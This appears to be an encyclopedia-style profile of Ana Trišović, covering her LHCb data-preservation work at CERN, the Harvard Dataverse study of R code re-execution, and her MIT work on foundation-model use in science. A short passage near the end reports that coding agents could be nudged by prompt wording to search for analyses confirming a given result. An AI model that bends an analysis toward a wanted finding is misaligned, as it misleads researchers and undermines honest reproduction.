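# Ana Trišović: research on data preservation, reproducible code and the use of AI in science

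## Her career and the ideas behind it

Ana Trišović (often spelled Trisovic in English) is a computer scientist from Serbia who studies how scientists use data, software and artificial intelligence (AI). She is a research scientist at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing and its economic effects. Early in her career she studied whether anyone can recover a published scientific result from the data and code behind it. More recently she has measured which AI models scientists use in their papers, and how those models compare with the ones developers are building.

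Both subjects belong to the science of science, a field that studies research itself, using published papers, deposited datasets and the scripts that produced the papers' results from the data.

### Education and posts

Trišović took two undergraduate degrees in Serbia in 2014, in computer science at Union University and in engineering at the University of Belgrade. Two years earlier she had taken a free online MIT course on data analysis in the programming language Python, which her own school did not offer. "That course changed my life," she said in MIT News' *For this computer scientist, MIT Open Learning was the start*, a 2025 interview, and she has considered herself a Python coder throughout her career. (Her large study of other people's code is about R, a different language.)

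She went from Serbia to the University of Cambridge and to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and completed her doctorate in computer science in 2018. Her thesis was on data preservation and reproducibility at LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. According to Harvard University's *Ana Trisovic*, a biography from a 2022 event site, she held Newnham College's Muir Wood studentship, a place in CERN's doctoral student programme and a Google Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship as a doctoral student.

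Her first job after her doctorate was at the University of Chicago, on a postdoctoral fellowship from the Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR), an American nonprofit that places recent PhDs in libraries and research institutions. She split her time between the University Library and the Energy Policy Institute, and worked on keeping research data safe and accessible, according to OpenForum Europe's *Ana Trisovic*.

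By March 2021 she was a Sloan postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS). IQSS develops Dataverse, free software that universities use to run public archives for research data; more than 60 institutions used it at the time. Trišović investigated how such archives can help other people reproduce research, and what most often goes wrong when they try. She also contributed to the Harvard Data Commons, another infrastructure project. The main product of these years was *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021), for which the team ran R code from more than 2,000 deposits at Harvard's own archive. The journal *Scientific Data* published the final version in February 2022 (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022).

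She then became a research associate at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, her last post before MIT. She moved to MIT between 2022 and 2024. Harvard's 2022 event site lists her as a Sloan fellow, while OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank on open technology, introduced her as a FutureTech research scientist at its 2024 symposium. She still holds that title, which appears on her pages at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). CSAIL last updated its page in December 2025.

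Alongside these jobs she has done much unpaid work to support open science. By 2024 she was an editor of the *Journal of Open Source Software* and a member of the *Journal of Systems Research* review board and the *Harvard Data Science Review* early-career board. She also sat on the National Academies' US National Committee for CODATA, an international body on research data.

### FutureTech and her collaborators

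Neil Thompson founded MIT FutureTech in 2019 and directs it. He holds a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics, and the group's interests span a similar mix of fields. FutureTech says it aims to identify the economic and technical trends that drive progress in computing and AI, and to work out what they mean for science and prosperity. The CSAIL page lists Thompson, Tess Fagan, Jayson Lynch, Jonathan Rosenfeld and Martin Fleming as leads.

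It is a big operation by academic standards. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson* lists over 110 researchers and more than $25 million in funding since the start. Its members' 2026 papers include a survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, a study that finds AI will displace jobs substantially but gradually, and an analysis of 809 language models that tests whether the leading developers have a "secret sauce" beyond computing power. Trišović's research on AI in science is one part of the group's work.

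The funders include the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as well as the companies Accenture and IBM. Thompson also has research partnerships with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Such ties are ordinary for a computing group at MIT, but they are relevant when Trišović's work concerns industry's hold over AI, as it sometimes does.

Her collaborators changed with her subject. At Harvard she worked mainly with Mercè Crosas of IQSS, and also with the Dataverse team, on data archives and reproducibility. Crosas co-authored the R study, as did Matthew Lau, then at an ecology institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Thomas Pasquier, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia.

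At MIT she works with Thompson and Alex Fogelson. The three of them and Janakan Sivaloganathan wrote *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of AI models in science that draws on more than half a million papers. She and Fogelson share first authorship, and she and Thompson are the corresponding authors.

### The terms she works with

Several terms in this field have similar but distinct meanings, which an example helps to show. Suppose a political scientist surveys 2,000 people, analyses the answers with a short script, and reports that postal voting raised turnout by 3 percentage points.

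*Computational reproducibility* means getting the reported result again from the same data and code. A reader who downloads the survey file, runs the script on it and gets the same 3 points has reproduced the finding.

*Re-execution* is a less demanding test than reproduction. It means running published code again to see whether it finishes without an error, whatever it outputs. If the reader's run finishes but prints 5 points instead of the published figure, re-execution has succeeded even though the result was not reproduced.

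*Replication with new data* tests the claim itself. In the example, a second team would survey another 2,000 people and look for the effect again. A reproducible finding can still fail this test, for instance because the first sample was unusual. The bundle of data, code and documentation that researchers deposit alongside a paper is called a *replication package*, although it mainly allows reproduction. In the example, it would hold the survey file, the script and a page of instructions.

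*Provenance* is the record of which data, software and settings produced a file or result. For the turnout chart, it could be a note stored with the chart, listing the versions of the survey file and R used to make it.

A *container* is a packaged copy of a software environment that lets the same code run on another machine. For the R study, Trisovic and colleagues built one that held a Linux operating system and three versions of R, each with about 200 popular add-on packages, so that every script ran in the same environment.

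Her MIT work also uses the term *foundation model*, which means a large pretrained AI model that people can reuse or adapt for many tasks. For example, ResNet was trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and a biologist can retrain it with modest resources to sort microscope images. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the European Union's AI Act and the US Department of Homeland Security each define the term differently. Trišović and her co-authors chose a definition based on usefulness to scientists, under which a foundation model takes a lot of money, data and expertise to build but little to reuse. This choice affects everything they count, because it includes image-recognition systems from the mid-2010s as well as the chatbots that most people now associate with the term.

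An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, run and keep. A laboratory that stores a copy of ResNet on its own server can still use that exact copy in ten years. It cannot do this with GPT-4, whose parameters OpenAI did not release.

### Why code that runs may not reproduce a result

The difference between re-execution and reproducibility matters most for understanding Trišović's Harvard work, because scientists care about reproducibility, but re-execution is what a computer can check thousands of times.

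A script can finish without an error message and still print the wrong number. One cause is a change in the software it depends on. R scripts use libraries, which are add-on packages of ready-made functions, and R installs the newest version of each by default. Trišović and colleagues point out that if the author used an older version, the library may install properly and then not work as expected. The author might also deposit a corrected data file instead of the one used for the published table, or write an analysis that draws random numbers without fixing the starting point, so every run gives slightly different estimates.

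Trisovic and colleagues briefly looked at how large the gap was in practice. Out of 2,085 replication packages, they found 127 in which every R file ran successfully. They picked three of these at random and tried to compare the output with the results the original researchers had reported.

The first package belonged to an article in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* and held three R files, one for each study in the article, with the logs from the original runs. Two of the new logs were almost identical to the old ones and had identical tables. The third nearly matched, but some decimal digits were different. That run had produced a warning that one library was not available for the version of R in use, which may explain the difference.

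The second package, from *Research & Politics*, had a single script, meant to draw a correlation plot. The script printed two correlation coefficients but could not save the plot because part of the underlying Linux system was broken. The run still counted as a success.

In the third, from the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, the main script printed the expected estimates and probabilities. Its plots did not appear because they were supposed to open in pop-up windows, which the container suppressed.

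The team suggests that successful re-execution "might be a good indicator" that a result will be reproducible. The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from only three packages, all from the best-performing 6% of the collection. The three cases do illustrate well how code can run without crashing and still fall short, by a few decimal places or a missing figure.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of reading too much into a crash. A crash shows that other people cannot use the code as it stands, but it is little evidence about whether the finding is right. Many R scripts begin with a line that points to a folder on the author's own computer. Such a script crashes on any other computer, yet may give exactly the published result once somebody edits that line. Some of the scripts that failed in the Harvard study would have run if they had been opened in RStudio, the program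 many R users work in, or if a folder had been available for their output.

*OpenSAFELY*, a paper on a platform for analysing electronic health records, cites the R study and also treats rerunning code successfully as a minimal standard, because the output can still differ from the reported numbers.

### From reproducibility to AI

By her own account, Trišović has kept studying the same subject in moving from R scripts to foundation models, as the tools scientists use have changed. She told MIT News that for many years she had been looking at "the science of science", with research reproducibility as her example, and that AI now "introduces new challenges" she wants to examine. She mentioned AI's effects on the scientific method and its democratization, which in this debate means how widely people outside a few rich companies can obtain and use it.

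A paper that relies on an AI model depends on it much as an R script depends on its libraries. With an open-weight model, the author can say exactly which version produced the result, and a reader can download it and put it in a container with the rest of the code. With a closed model, the reader depends on the company still offering the same version. Trišović and colleagues also raise this concern. They report that most of the models scientists use are open but that use of closed ones is growing faster, which they see as a risk to the long-term openness of AI for research.

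She also used a similar method in both projects, having software go through a very large body of published research for an indirect sign of what she wanted to know. At Harvard the sign was whether a script crashed, and at MIT it is the wording around a citation, which indicates whether a paper used a model or only mentioned it. Such signs make it possible to cover a whole literature, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, a paper that cites a model once in its introduction and later uses it without citing it again will not be counted as using it.

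Her own AI research could become hard to reproduce, a problem she used to study in other people's work. In July 2025 she presented an analysis of foundation models in science at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. In the abstract, Trisovic (2025), in *SORS*, she warns that industry's control over talent and resources could affect the independence of academic research. She used GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, to sort the papers by how they used AI, so anyone who wants to repeat that step exactly will need OpenAI to keep the model available.

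## Preserving physics data and analyses at CERN

Trišović's doctoral research dealt with irreplaceable data from LHCb, one of the four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. LHCb studies small differences between matter and antimatter by recording how particles containing beauty or charm quarks decay. It began recording proton collisions in 2010, and the collaboration now has about 1,400 scientists, engineers and technicians.

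### Why keeping the files is not enough

Physicists return to old collision data for decades. According to *REANA* (Šimko, 2018), collaborations still publish papers about 15 years after data taking ends. The JADE experiment's data, taken between 1979 and 1986, were still unique some 35 years later. Old data may also be the quickest way to test a theory proposed after the machine stopped running.

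Storing data is expensive, but physicists know how to do it. Couturier, a CERN software engineer who worked with Trišović, writes in the doctoral thesis *Lepton Flavour Universality and Analysis Frameworks* that LHCb had about 80 petabytes on tape in 2023 and keeps two tape copies of everything it cannot regenerate. The software and other material needed to use the data are harder to preserve. In *LHC plans for open data future*, Gibney reports a warning from Cristinel Diaconu, who chaired the field's study group on preservation, that software, algorithms and reference plots often degrade or disappear with time.

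To read LHCb's files, for example, a physicist needs the experiment's own applications, which are part of a collection of programs with millions of lines of code. Those programs in turn need an operating system. LHCb first used a system related to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, for which support ended in 2017. A system from that era will not recognise the hardware in a modern computer.

Physicists who reuse the data also need to know the settings used to filter it. CERN Open Data's *LHCb Stripping V21 CHARM Stream D2XMUMU-PICAL Line* documents one of the hundreds of filters that sort LHCb's collisions. This filter ran on only 1% of events, so a physicist who had its output but did not know that setting would underestimate the number of matching decays by a factor of 100.

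### A map from data to software

Trišović's 2018 thesis, *Data preservation and reproducibility at the LHCb experiment at CERN*, starts with her finding that the links between LHCb's datasets and the information about how LHCb had processed them were obscure. The information was spread across several internal databases, web portals and wiki pages.

Her solution was a graph database. Each node represents data with their processing information, software, or the computing environment, and an edge between two nodes means that one depends on the other. The database covered LHCb's official data production from 2010 to 2015, as she explained in *LHCb data and software dependencies in the long-term future preservation* (2016).

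One example is the charm data from 2012, which she later used herself. Edges connect this dataset to the year, the beam energy of 4,000 GeV, and the two processing rounds that produced it, which LHCb calls Reco14 and Stripping21. In Reco14, a program called Brunel turned raw detector signals into particle tracks. In Stripping21, another program, DaVinci, selected the collisions worth studying. More edges connect the version of each program to the packages it requires, and eventually to Gaudi, the framework that all of LHCb's applications are built on. By following these edges, a physicist can find out which software to install, and on what kind of system, to work with the 2012 data.

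If somebody finds a bug in one version of Brunel, they can also use the same graph to find every dataset that version processed. Her conference slides, *Preservation of the software dependencies and data provenance at the LHCb experiment* (2016), list this use, along with finding obsolete software that LHCb could archive.

The database does not seem to have become the permanent central record she intended. The collaboration's description of the rebuilt detector, *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023), cites her paper about the database. But around the same time, Couturier, who co-authored her 2016 conference contribution on it, wrote that some of the information needed to interpret LHCb files was still scattered across several places, including a wiki that software could not query.

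### Rebuilding the environment in containers

Knowing which software a dataset needs is only useful if that software still runs. Trišović used the database to recreate LHCb's computing environment in containers and process data on cloud machines, outside the experiment's own infrastructure. She found that the physics events in the output were identical to those in LHCb's official data.

This is a far stricter test than re-execution. It is possible even for simulated collisions, which depend on random numbers, because LHCb records the starting point of its random number generator.

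The method worked in the test on the computers of the time, but there are some reasons to doubt that it will work in 2040. Her containers loaded LHCb's programs from CVMFS, a network file system that CERN runs, so somebody has to keep that system or a copy of it running. Containers also rely on the Linux kernel of the machine they run on, so Couturier thinks virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, might suit long-term preservation better. He adds that changing the processor type can produce results that are equivalent but no longer bit-for-bit identical.

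### Storing the settings inside the data

Analysts rarely work directly on the official files. They extract the decays they are studying into smaller tables called ntuples, and the record of where the data came from and how it was processed is often lost at this step. *Provenance tracking in the LHCb software* (Trisovic, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that saves this record in the ntuple file itself.

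They begin with the observation that dozens of reproducibility tools exist and few researchers use them. Researchers are short of time, and each tool takes some learning. The team therefore built theirs into Gaudi, which LHCb analysts already had to run to get their data. (Social scientists, whose code she studied next, share no such framework.)

An analyst starts a Gaudi job with a Python file of settings. Gaudi applies them, loops over the collisions and writes the output. The service waits until the end of the job because only some of the settings are in force before then. It collects the configuration of every algorithm, tool and service, and saves it in the output file as a list of names and values. The paper's example is a file of candidate decays of a charm particle into a kaon and two muons, in which one entry gives the application's version as DaVinci v42r3.

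To remake the dataset, a user extracts the list and passes it back to Gaudi, which treats it like the original settings file. This works even if the analyst has since changed or lost that file.

The paper gives plausible examples of what can go wrong without such a record. Analysts commonly ask for the "latest" version of an application, but a year later that will be a different version, which may produce slightly different data. Someone might also use one settings file to make a dozen similar datasets and label the 2011 data as 2012.

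The record includes the software version but not the software itself, so it still depends on someone preserving DaVinci v42r3. It also covers only the steps that run in Gaudi, and much of the later analysis happens in other tools.

A more awkward problem is that analysts had to switch the service on by adding one line to their settings, and those who are too busy to write down a version number may well not do this either. The paper gives no figures on how many did.

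### Trying to repeat a physics analysis

Trišović also tried to reproduce the major parts of an existing LHCb analysis, a search for very rare decays of charm particles, by following its public and internal documentation. The code for her simulated sample (Trisovic, *LHCb production demo*) specifies decays in which a D meson, which contains a charm quark, turns into a lighter particle, such as a kaon, and two muons.

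The collider makes many charm particles but far more of other particles that look similar, so most of the work is in the selection. In *analysis case study*, Trisovic, Tully and colleagues describe three stages. The trigger selects collisions, the collaboration's central filter narrows them further, and a multivariate analysis then weighs several measurements together to separate signal from background. Anyone repeating the search needs the details of all three stages.

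The original study used data from 2011, while the team used data from both 2011 and 2012. The exercise could test whether other people could follow the method, but it was not a strict check of computational reproducibility, because the extra data would change the result even if every step were right.

The attempt to reproduce an analysis succeeded in part. The thesis reports that it revealed barriers to reproducibility and specific points where documentation was lacking. Couturier later looked through the code repositories of published LHCb analyses and found gaps that would stop such an attempt. There was no standard way to find out which input data an analysis had used. To learn the order of the steps, a reader had to go through a long internal note and match each step to a script.

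The scripts in the case study's own repository work only after the user creates two folders by hand, and the repository's data may be available only to people affiliated with CERN.

### CERN's portals and *Open is not enough*

CERN runs two services for keeping research materials. CERN Open Data, launched in November 2014, offers data, software and documentation to the public. CERN Analysis Preservation is closed to outsiders. Physicists use it to record what went into an analysis, including the input data, the code and the internal review.

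Trišović's contribution to the closed portal was a function that preserves Docker images, the saved files used to start containers, and source code from git repositories, which track every change to a program. Storing both in one central place is sensible because a link to a repository stops working if the owner deletes it, and old code may not run without its environment.

*Open is not enough* (Chen, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues, 2019), the *Nature Physics* paper mentioned in Trišović's MIT biography, came from the same circle of researchers. Its first author, Xiaoli Chen, had also worked on the charm case study. Trišović is the fourteenth of 24 authors, but the first 17 are listed alphabetically, so her position does not indicate how much she contributed.

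The paper argues that reproducibility takes more than openness, and presents solutions from particle physics as good practice for other fields. CERN Courier explains that people need runnable examples with the software, workflows and computing environment to repeat or verify an analysis, and that it is often too late to document these after publication. The charm case study supports this argument. Its team found gaps even with access to LHCb's internal documents, which no open data policy would give an outsider.

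### Was it the first such study?

Trišović presents her thesis as the first study at the collider of how to preserve data and reproduce data-science research, a claim that is too strong if taken literally.

Particle physicists had set up an international study group on data preservation in 2009, before the collider's first main run. CMS, another of the collider's experiments, already used a provenance system called CRISTAL. *Towards Provenance and Traceability in CRISTAL for HEP* (2014) says that the system had been in development and active use at CERN for a decade. LHCb also had its own projects, and Amerio (2015), in *DP activities in LHCb*, describes plans to check old software releases regularly by comparing new samples with old ones.

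Trišović's graph database also had a predecessor. *Ariadne* (Shapoval, Clemencic and Cattaneo, 2013) presented a system that used Neo4j, the database software Trišović also chose, to track relationships between LHCb's software versions, detector conditions and processing types. Marco Clemencic later co-wrote the provenance paper with her. Ariadne was mainly meant to prevent crashes and wrong results in current data processing, whereas Trišović's database was also meant for people returning to the data years later.

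These earlier projects built systems for preservation or tracking. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Trišović combined such work with an attempt to repeat a finished analysis and record where the attempt stalled. According to the CRISTAL paper, very little work had addressed the provenance needs of particle physics in the collider's era.

### What LHCb does now

LHCb adopted a plan for preserving analyses in December 2017. *LHCb Analysis Preservation Roadmap*, which Trišović co-wrote with Neubert, Gligorov and colleagues, calls for analysts to preserve their code repositories and the final ntuples behind a paper's plots, and encourages automated workflows. Nearly all LHCb analyses published since 2018 have a repository.

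The rest has gone more slowly. Fitzgerald (2024) reported in *LHCb Analysis Preservation and Open Data Activities* that, by October 2024, analysts had to follow part of the plan to get approval to write a paper, and that they often used the workflow program Snakemake. He said the remainder was still in progress and would need more resources.

The biggest change is in how analysts get their ntuples. They used to run their own jobs on the computing grid. About 11% of those jobs failed in the year to October 2023. Now analysts can submit a short description of what they want to a central system called Analysis Productions, which tests the request, runs it and records where every file came from. Analysts had submitted more than 2,000 productions by mid-2025, according to *The LHCb Sprucing and Analysis Productions* (Abdelmotteleb, Bertolin and colleagues, 2025).

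This system keeps provenance in a central catalogue, whereas Trišović's service stored it inside the ntuple. It also avoids the weakness of her design, because it records provenance automatically and analysts benefit from using it by having somebody else look after their computing jobs.

Her idea of a file that carries its own settings has a close parallel elsewhere in LHCb. Since the collider's third run, which began in 2022, the centrally filtered files that feed Analysis Productions have stored the options used to make them. Abdelmotteleb and colleagues do not cite her work, and LHCb had stored other information in the same part of its files since the first run, so the resemblance does not prove that her work influenced this feature.

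They also note that an analysis with well-preserved code and software can still fail because it can no longer connect to the system that holds its data, for instance after a security protocol goes out of use. Neither containers nor stored settings solve this problem. LHCb addresses it with a small tool called apd, which looks up files by their properties, so the collaboration can replace the underlying storage without rewriting old analyses.

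In December 2023 LHCb finished releasing the data from its first run, about one petabyte, to the public on the CERN Open Data portal. The data from later runs are too large to publish in the same way, so LHCb has built a web form, the Ntuple Wizard, where people choose the decays they want. The collaboration reviews each request, produces the ntuple and posts it on the portal. In October 2024 LHCb was about to let some outside theorists try the service.

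## Does published research code still run? The Harvard Dataverse study

Political scientists and economists don't have a shared framework like LHCb's, so they write their own scripts. If they share them, they often upload them to a public archive along with the data. At Harvard, Trišović tested what happens when someone else downloads these files and runs the code.

The packages came from Harvard Dataverse, the university's archive, which held more than 40,000 datasets at the time. It started with social science and now accepts every field. Researchers usually prepare and upload their replication packages themselves. A typical package in the study had eight files that took up about 3 MB, including two R scripts with about 320 lines of code between them. A readme or other documentation came with 57% of the packages.

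### How the team ran the code

In early slides on the project, Trisovic described the aim as imitating an outside researcher who downloads a package, installs the libraries it uses and tries to rerun the code. The team found 2,170 packages with R code, published between 2010 and July 2020, and managed to download 2,109 of them, containing 9,078 R files. R is free, which made it easier to test on this scale than Stata, the other popular language in the archive.

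For each package, a cloud machine started a fresh container, downloaded the files into one folder and ran every script under three versions of R, released in 2015, 2019 and 2020. Each file could run for up to an hour and each package for up to five hours. A file counted as a success if it finished under any of the three versions, and as a failure only if it crashed under all three. If it never finished and at least one attempt timed out, the team left it out of the success rate.

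They did all this twice, once with the original code and once after an automatic cleaning step. The cleaning converted every script to a standard text encoding and cut file paths down to the file name, so that a script that loaded survey.csv from its author's desktop would load it from the download folder instead. It also changed each line that loads a library so that it first installs the library if it is missing.

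The replacement line, as printed in the paper, installs a missing library but does not load it, so the script's next command could still fail. Trišović also tried a version that loaded the library. In the notes to the study's code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *dataverse-r-study*, she writes that the printed version performed best.

Cleaning the code removed every error from the command that sets the working folder and cut library errors from 850 to 496. It never broke a script that had worked before. But most of the scripts in which it fixed an error then crashed on another, more complicated one.

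### Half the files never got a result

Other people quote two figures from the abstract, that 74% of the files failed at first and 56% failed after cleaning. Zimmer's article in *The Scientist*, *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*, uses both, and so does *OpenSAFELY*. The first three columns below give the file counts from the main results table, which is the same in the preprint and the journal version. The last column is calculated from those counts.

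| | Succeeded | Crashed | Ran out of time | Success rate without timeouts | Success rate if timeouts count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 952 | 2,878 | 3,829 | 25% | 12% |
| Cleaned code | 1,472 | 2,223 | 3,719 | 40% | 20% |
| Best of both | 1,581 | 1,238 | 5,790 | 56% | 18% |

Half of the files in the first run timed out. The success rate would be 12% if none of them would have worked and 62% if all of them would have. A script that has run for an hour has probably got past its opening lines, where folder and library errors tend to occur, so the 25% figure may make research code look worse than it is. But the team also dropped files that crashed under two versions of R and timed out under the third, which makes the result look better.

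Trisovic and colleagues blame some of the timeouts on their budget. They had used up their cloud credits by renting machines with 1,024 GB of memory, far more than the scripts needed.

The abstract and the table give different failure rates. In the table, 75% of the original files and 60% of the cleaned files crashed, compared with 74% and 56% in the abstract. The 56% in the table's last row is a success rate, so it cannot be the source of the abstract's 56% failure rate. The main text gives the increase in the success rate after cleaning as "about 10%", but the table shows a gain of 15 percentage points and the abstract implies 18.

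Trišović's notes on the code contain a possible reason for the mismatch. Cleaned scripts often ran longer, so fewer finished in time. She therefore studied how the errors changed using only files that had a result in both runs. The abstract's figures may come from this smaller set, but neither version of the paper confirms this, and the "about 10%" would still not fit. The mismatch remains in the journal version, where the main change to this sentence of the abstract was to replace "crashed" with "failed to complete without error".

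The "best of both" row requires the most caution. It has 985 fewer crashes than the cleaned run but only 109 more successes. Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from files that crashed in one run and timed out in the other, and so dropped out of the calculation. If timeouts count as failures, this row is slightly worse than the cleaned code alone.

The table that sorts packages by outcome also has a smaller error. Its rows add up to 2,104 packages, but the printed total is 2,085.

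Still, most of the scripts that gave a clear result crashed when run automatically as deposited. The safest figures to quote are success rates of 25% before cleaning and 40% after, excluding timeouts.

### Broken libraries or missing files?

Scripts commonly failed when they pointed to folders that did not exist, called libraries that would not install, or used undefined variables, often because a file was missing. Trišović told Zimmer that R users can easily end up in "dependency hell", where they cannot install one library because it is incompatible with several others they need.

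R has tools that help with such problems, but hardly anyone in the sample used them. The team found no libraries for testing code, although researchers could have tested their scripts without depositing the tests. They also found no libraries for tracking provenance, which her Gaudi service did at LHCb. In the preprint they reported no tools for managing library versions, but in the journal version they reported one, renv, in two packages.

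The basic idea for the study came from a student, Christopher Chen. For his Harvard thesis, *Coding BetteR* (2018), he ran 2,839 R files from the same archive, and 85.6% of them failed. Matthew Lau and Thomas Pasquier worked with him on it before they joined Trišović's study. Her success rate was higher, possibly in part because she tried each script in three versions of R and installed many popular libraries beforehand.

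Chen also tried to repair the code automatically, with much less success. Of 2,329 scripts that had failed, only 62 ran after his fixes. Once he had fixed the library and folder errors, 60% of the scripts stopped because they could not find a data file. In at least 86% of those cases, the file was not in the package.

He concluded that the scripts had been broken from the start, because the failure rate stayed between 85% and 90% for every year from 2015 to 2018. If ageing software were to blame, older code should have failed more often. This evidence is weak because the period is short and a library update can break a recent script as easily as one from 2015. But Trisovic and colleagues found no significant link between a package's age and the R version that suited it, and in the journal version they could not tell whether older code had more errors overall.

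Both explanations can apply to the same script. A script stops at its first error, so a library that fails to load can hide a missing data file further down.

*Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues, 2025) later audited a different archive, the Open Science Framework (OSF). The scripts the team wanted had already disappeared from 32 of the 296 social science and psychology projects. Of the remaining 264, all but three lacked a file listing the libraries their code needed. The team's software worked out the list from the code, built a container for each project and ran 460 scripts, of which 119 (26%) finished.

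That is very close to the 25% for uncleaned code at Harvard, even though Saju and colleagues had tried to install the right libraries first. Missing packages were still the most common cause of failure (26%), followed by bad file or folder paths (19%) and missing objects or functions (18%). The two success rates are similar partly by luck, given the different methods and the timeouts at Harvard. Still, the similarity suggests that the Harvard result is not peculiar to one archive.

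### Does code that runs give the published result?

The Harvard team compared outputs with published results for only three packages. They were also reassured that their success rate resembled those of studies in which people tried to reproduce papers by hand. This is a weak argument, because the two kinds of study measure different things. In one of the manual studies, described by Zimmer, a Columbia University team reproduced 26% of 204 papers from *Science*, but they never got the code for more than half of the 204.

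Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026) provide a much better test in *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*. They requested the code for 1,123 articles based on the European Social Survey and obtained it for 35%. They then randomly selected 100 of these articles and tried to reproduce 699 results, fixing small problems such as file paths. The code produced exactly the published number for 51% of the results, a different number for 26% and no number for 23%.

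The code produced output for 537 results. Of these, 66% matched the published value exactly and 82% were within 10% of it. The differences rarely affected the conclusion. Of the results that differed, 96% kept the same sign. Only 14 of the 407 results with usable significance figures crossed the usual 5% threshold.

As the Harvard team guessed, running code is a fairly good sign that a finding will hold up, but it is much less reliable for the exact figures, about a third of which changed. R code might do worse, because all 100 articles used public survey data and Stata, which its makers design to keep old code working.

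A broader manuscript by Nosek, Errington and colleagues has similar results. They sampled 600 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018, and data were available for only 24% of them. Of the 145 papers the team could assess, about 53% were precisely reproducible and 72% were at least approximately reproducible.

### Do strict journals get better code?

More than 80 journals have their own collections in Harvard Dataverse. Files in these collections were only slightly more likely to run after cleaning (42%, compared with 40% overall). Trisovic and colleagues then sorted the journals with more than 30 packages each by how strict their data-sharing policies were. The least strict had no policy, while others encouraged sharing, required it or made the package part of their review. The strictest checked that the package produced the paper's results.

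The three journals with the highest success rates, *Political Science Research and Methods*, the *American Journal of Political Science* and *Political Analysis*, all had strict policies. At the *American Journal of Political Science*, somebody verifies a paper's results after the journal accepts it, which should catch a missing data file. Such checks probably have some effect on the success rates.

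But the study does not establish how much of the difference the policies caused. All three journals are in political science, and researchers who publish in them may do simpler analyses or have better habits than those in other fields. As Krähmer and colleagues point out, strict journals may also attract researchers who already work reproducibly. Comparing the same journals before and after they tightened their rules would be more convincing.

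The evidence from ecology has the same weakness. *Code-sharing policies are associated with increased reproducibility potential of ecological findings* (Sánchez-Tójar, Culina and colleagues, 2025) compared 314 articles from journals without a code-sharing policy with 346 from journals that had one. Only 4.8% of the articles in the first group came with code, and the rate was 5.6 times higher in the second. But where authors named their software, they left out version numbers more often in the journals with a policy (50% of articles, against 36%). A code-sharing policy can apparently get more authors to upload their code without improving how they document it.

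### What she recommends, and what Dataverse built

Trišović and colleagues recommend that researchers record library versions, use relative file paths, make the order of the scripts clear and prefer free software. They also suggest running the code in a clean environment before publishing it. In the journal version, they name more specific tools, including renv for library versions and Docker for containers.

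The advice about paths and clean environments is easy to follow and has the best support. The cleaning step fixed many path errors automatically, and a test run on a clean machine would reveal most missing files before they affected anyone else.

It is harder to know how much recording library versions would help, because the team never ran the scripts with their original libraries. Recording versions also helps only if someone can reinstall them. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) tried to reproduce eight studies, allowing up to 40 hours for each. The researchers had planned to use the software versions of the time, but had so much trouble with R that they used the latest versions and edited the code instead.

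For journals that lack the resources to verify code, Trišović and her co-authors suggest a simple review of the deposited files and a checklist. They also ask archives to store the commands that run each analysis. Without these commands, they could not tell which script in a package came first in their own study, and they may sometimes have run scripts in the wrong order.

Trišović had already worked on this problem with the Dataverse developers. In *Advancing computational reproducibility in the Dataverse data repository platform*, Trisovic, Durbin and colleagues (2020) note that archives keep files safe but do not capture the software needed to run them. Online services such as Code Ocean, Whole Tale, Binder and Renku run code in containers, but most do not promise to keep it if their funding runs out.

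The paper proposes connecting Dataverse and these services. A reader on a Dataverse page could press an "Explore" button, and one of the services would copy the package, build a container and open it in the browser. Authors could also send finished work from the service to the archive. In 2020 the button worked only with Whole Tale, and the other connections were at various stages of development.

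Dataverse also planned to encourage authors to deposit Dockerfiles, short text files with instructions for building a container. The developers decided against storing the finished containers because they would take up too much space. But building a container from a Dockerfile normally requires downloading the software again, which fails if that software is no longer online.

Trisovic also lists on her GitHub profile a small tool that publishes the contents of a code repository to Dataverse automatically.

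### Letting AI repair the code

AI coding agents can now do far more than the study's cleaning script, because they can read an error message, edit the code and try again. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested agents on five fully reproducible R-based studies that researchers had deliberately broken. The agents restored the results in 69% to 96% of runs, depending on the type of damage. A simpler method, in which a language model received structured prompts but could not work in the project itself, succeeded in 31% to 79%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, can reproduce a large share of published findings from the original data and code, and that Claude Code performs much better than Codex.

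If such agents become routine, a crash caused by a bad path or an outdated library will matter much less than it did in 2021. But agents cannot recover a data file that the author never uploaded, which was the most common problem Chen found after fixing the simpler errors. The experiments with Claude Code and Codex showed that subtle changes in a prompt's wording can lead agents to search for an analysis that confirms a given result, so anyone who relies on a repaired script needs to see what the agent changed.

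## How scientists use AI models: her research at MIT FutureTech

Papers that use an AI model normally cite the paper that introduced it, but so do many papers that don't use it. A review article might cite ResNet to explain the history of medical imaging, while a hospital team might cite it because they retrained ResNet on their own X-rays. Both papers add one to ResNet's citation count. At MIT, Trišović has tried to count only papers like the hospital team's, which use the model in their research.

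### Telling use from mention

*The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sorts citations into background, use and customization. Adoption includes both use, which means running the model as it is, and customization, which means training it further on new data.

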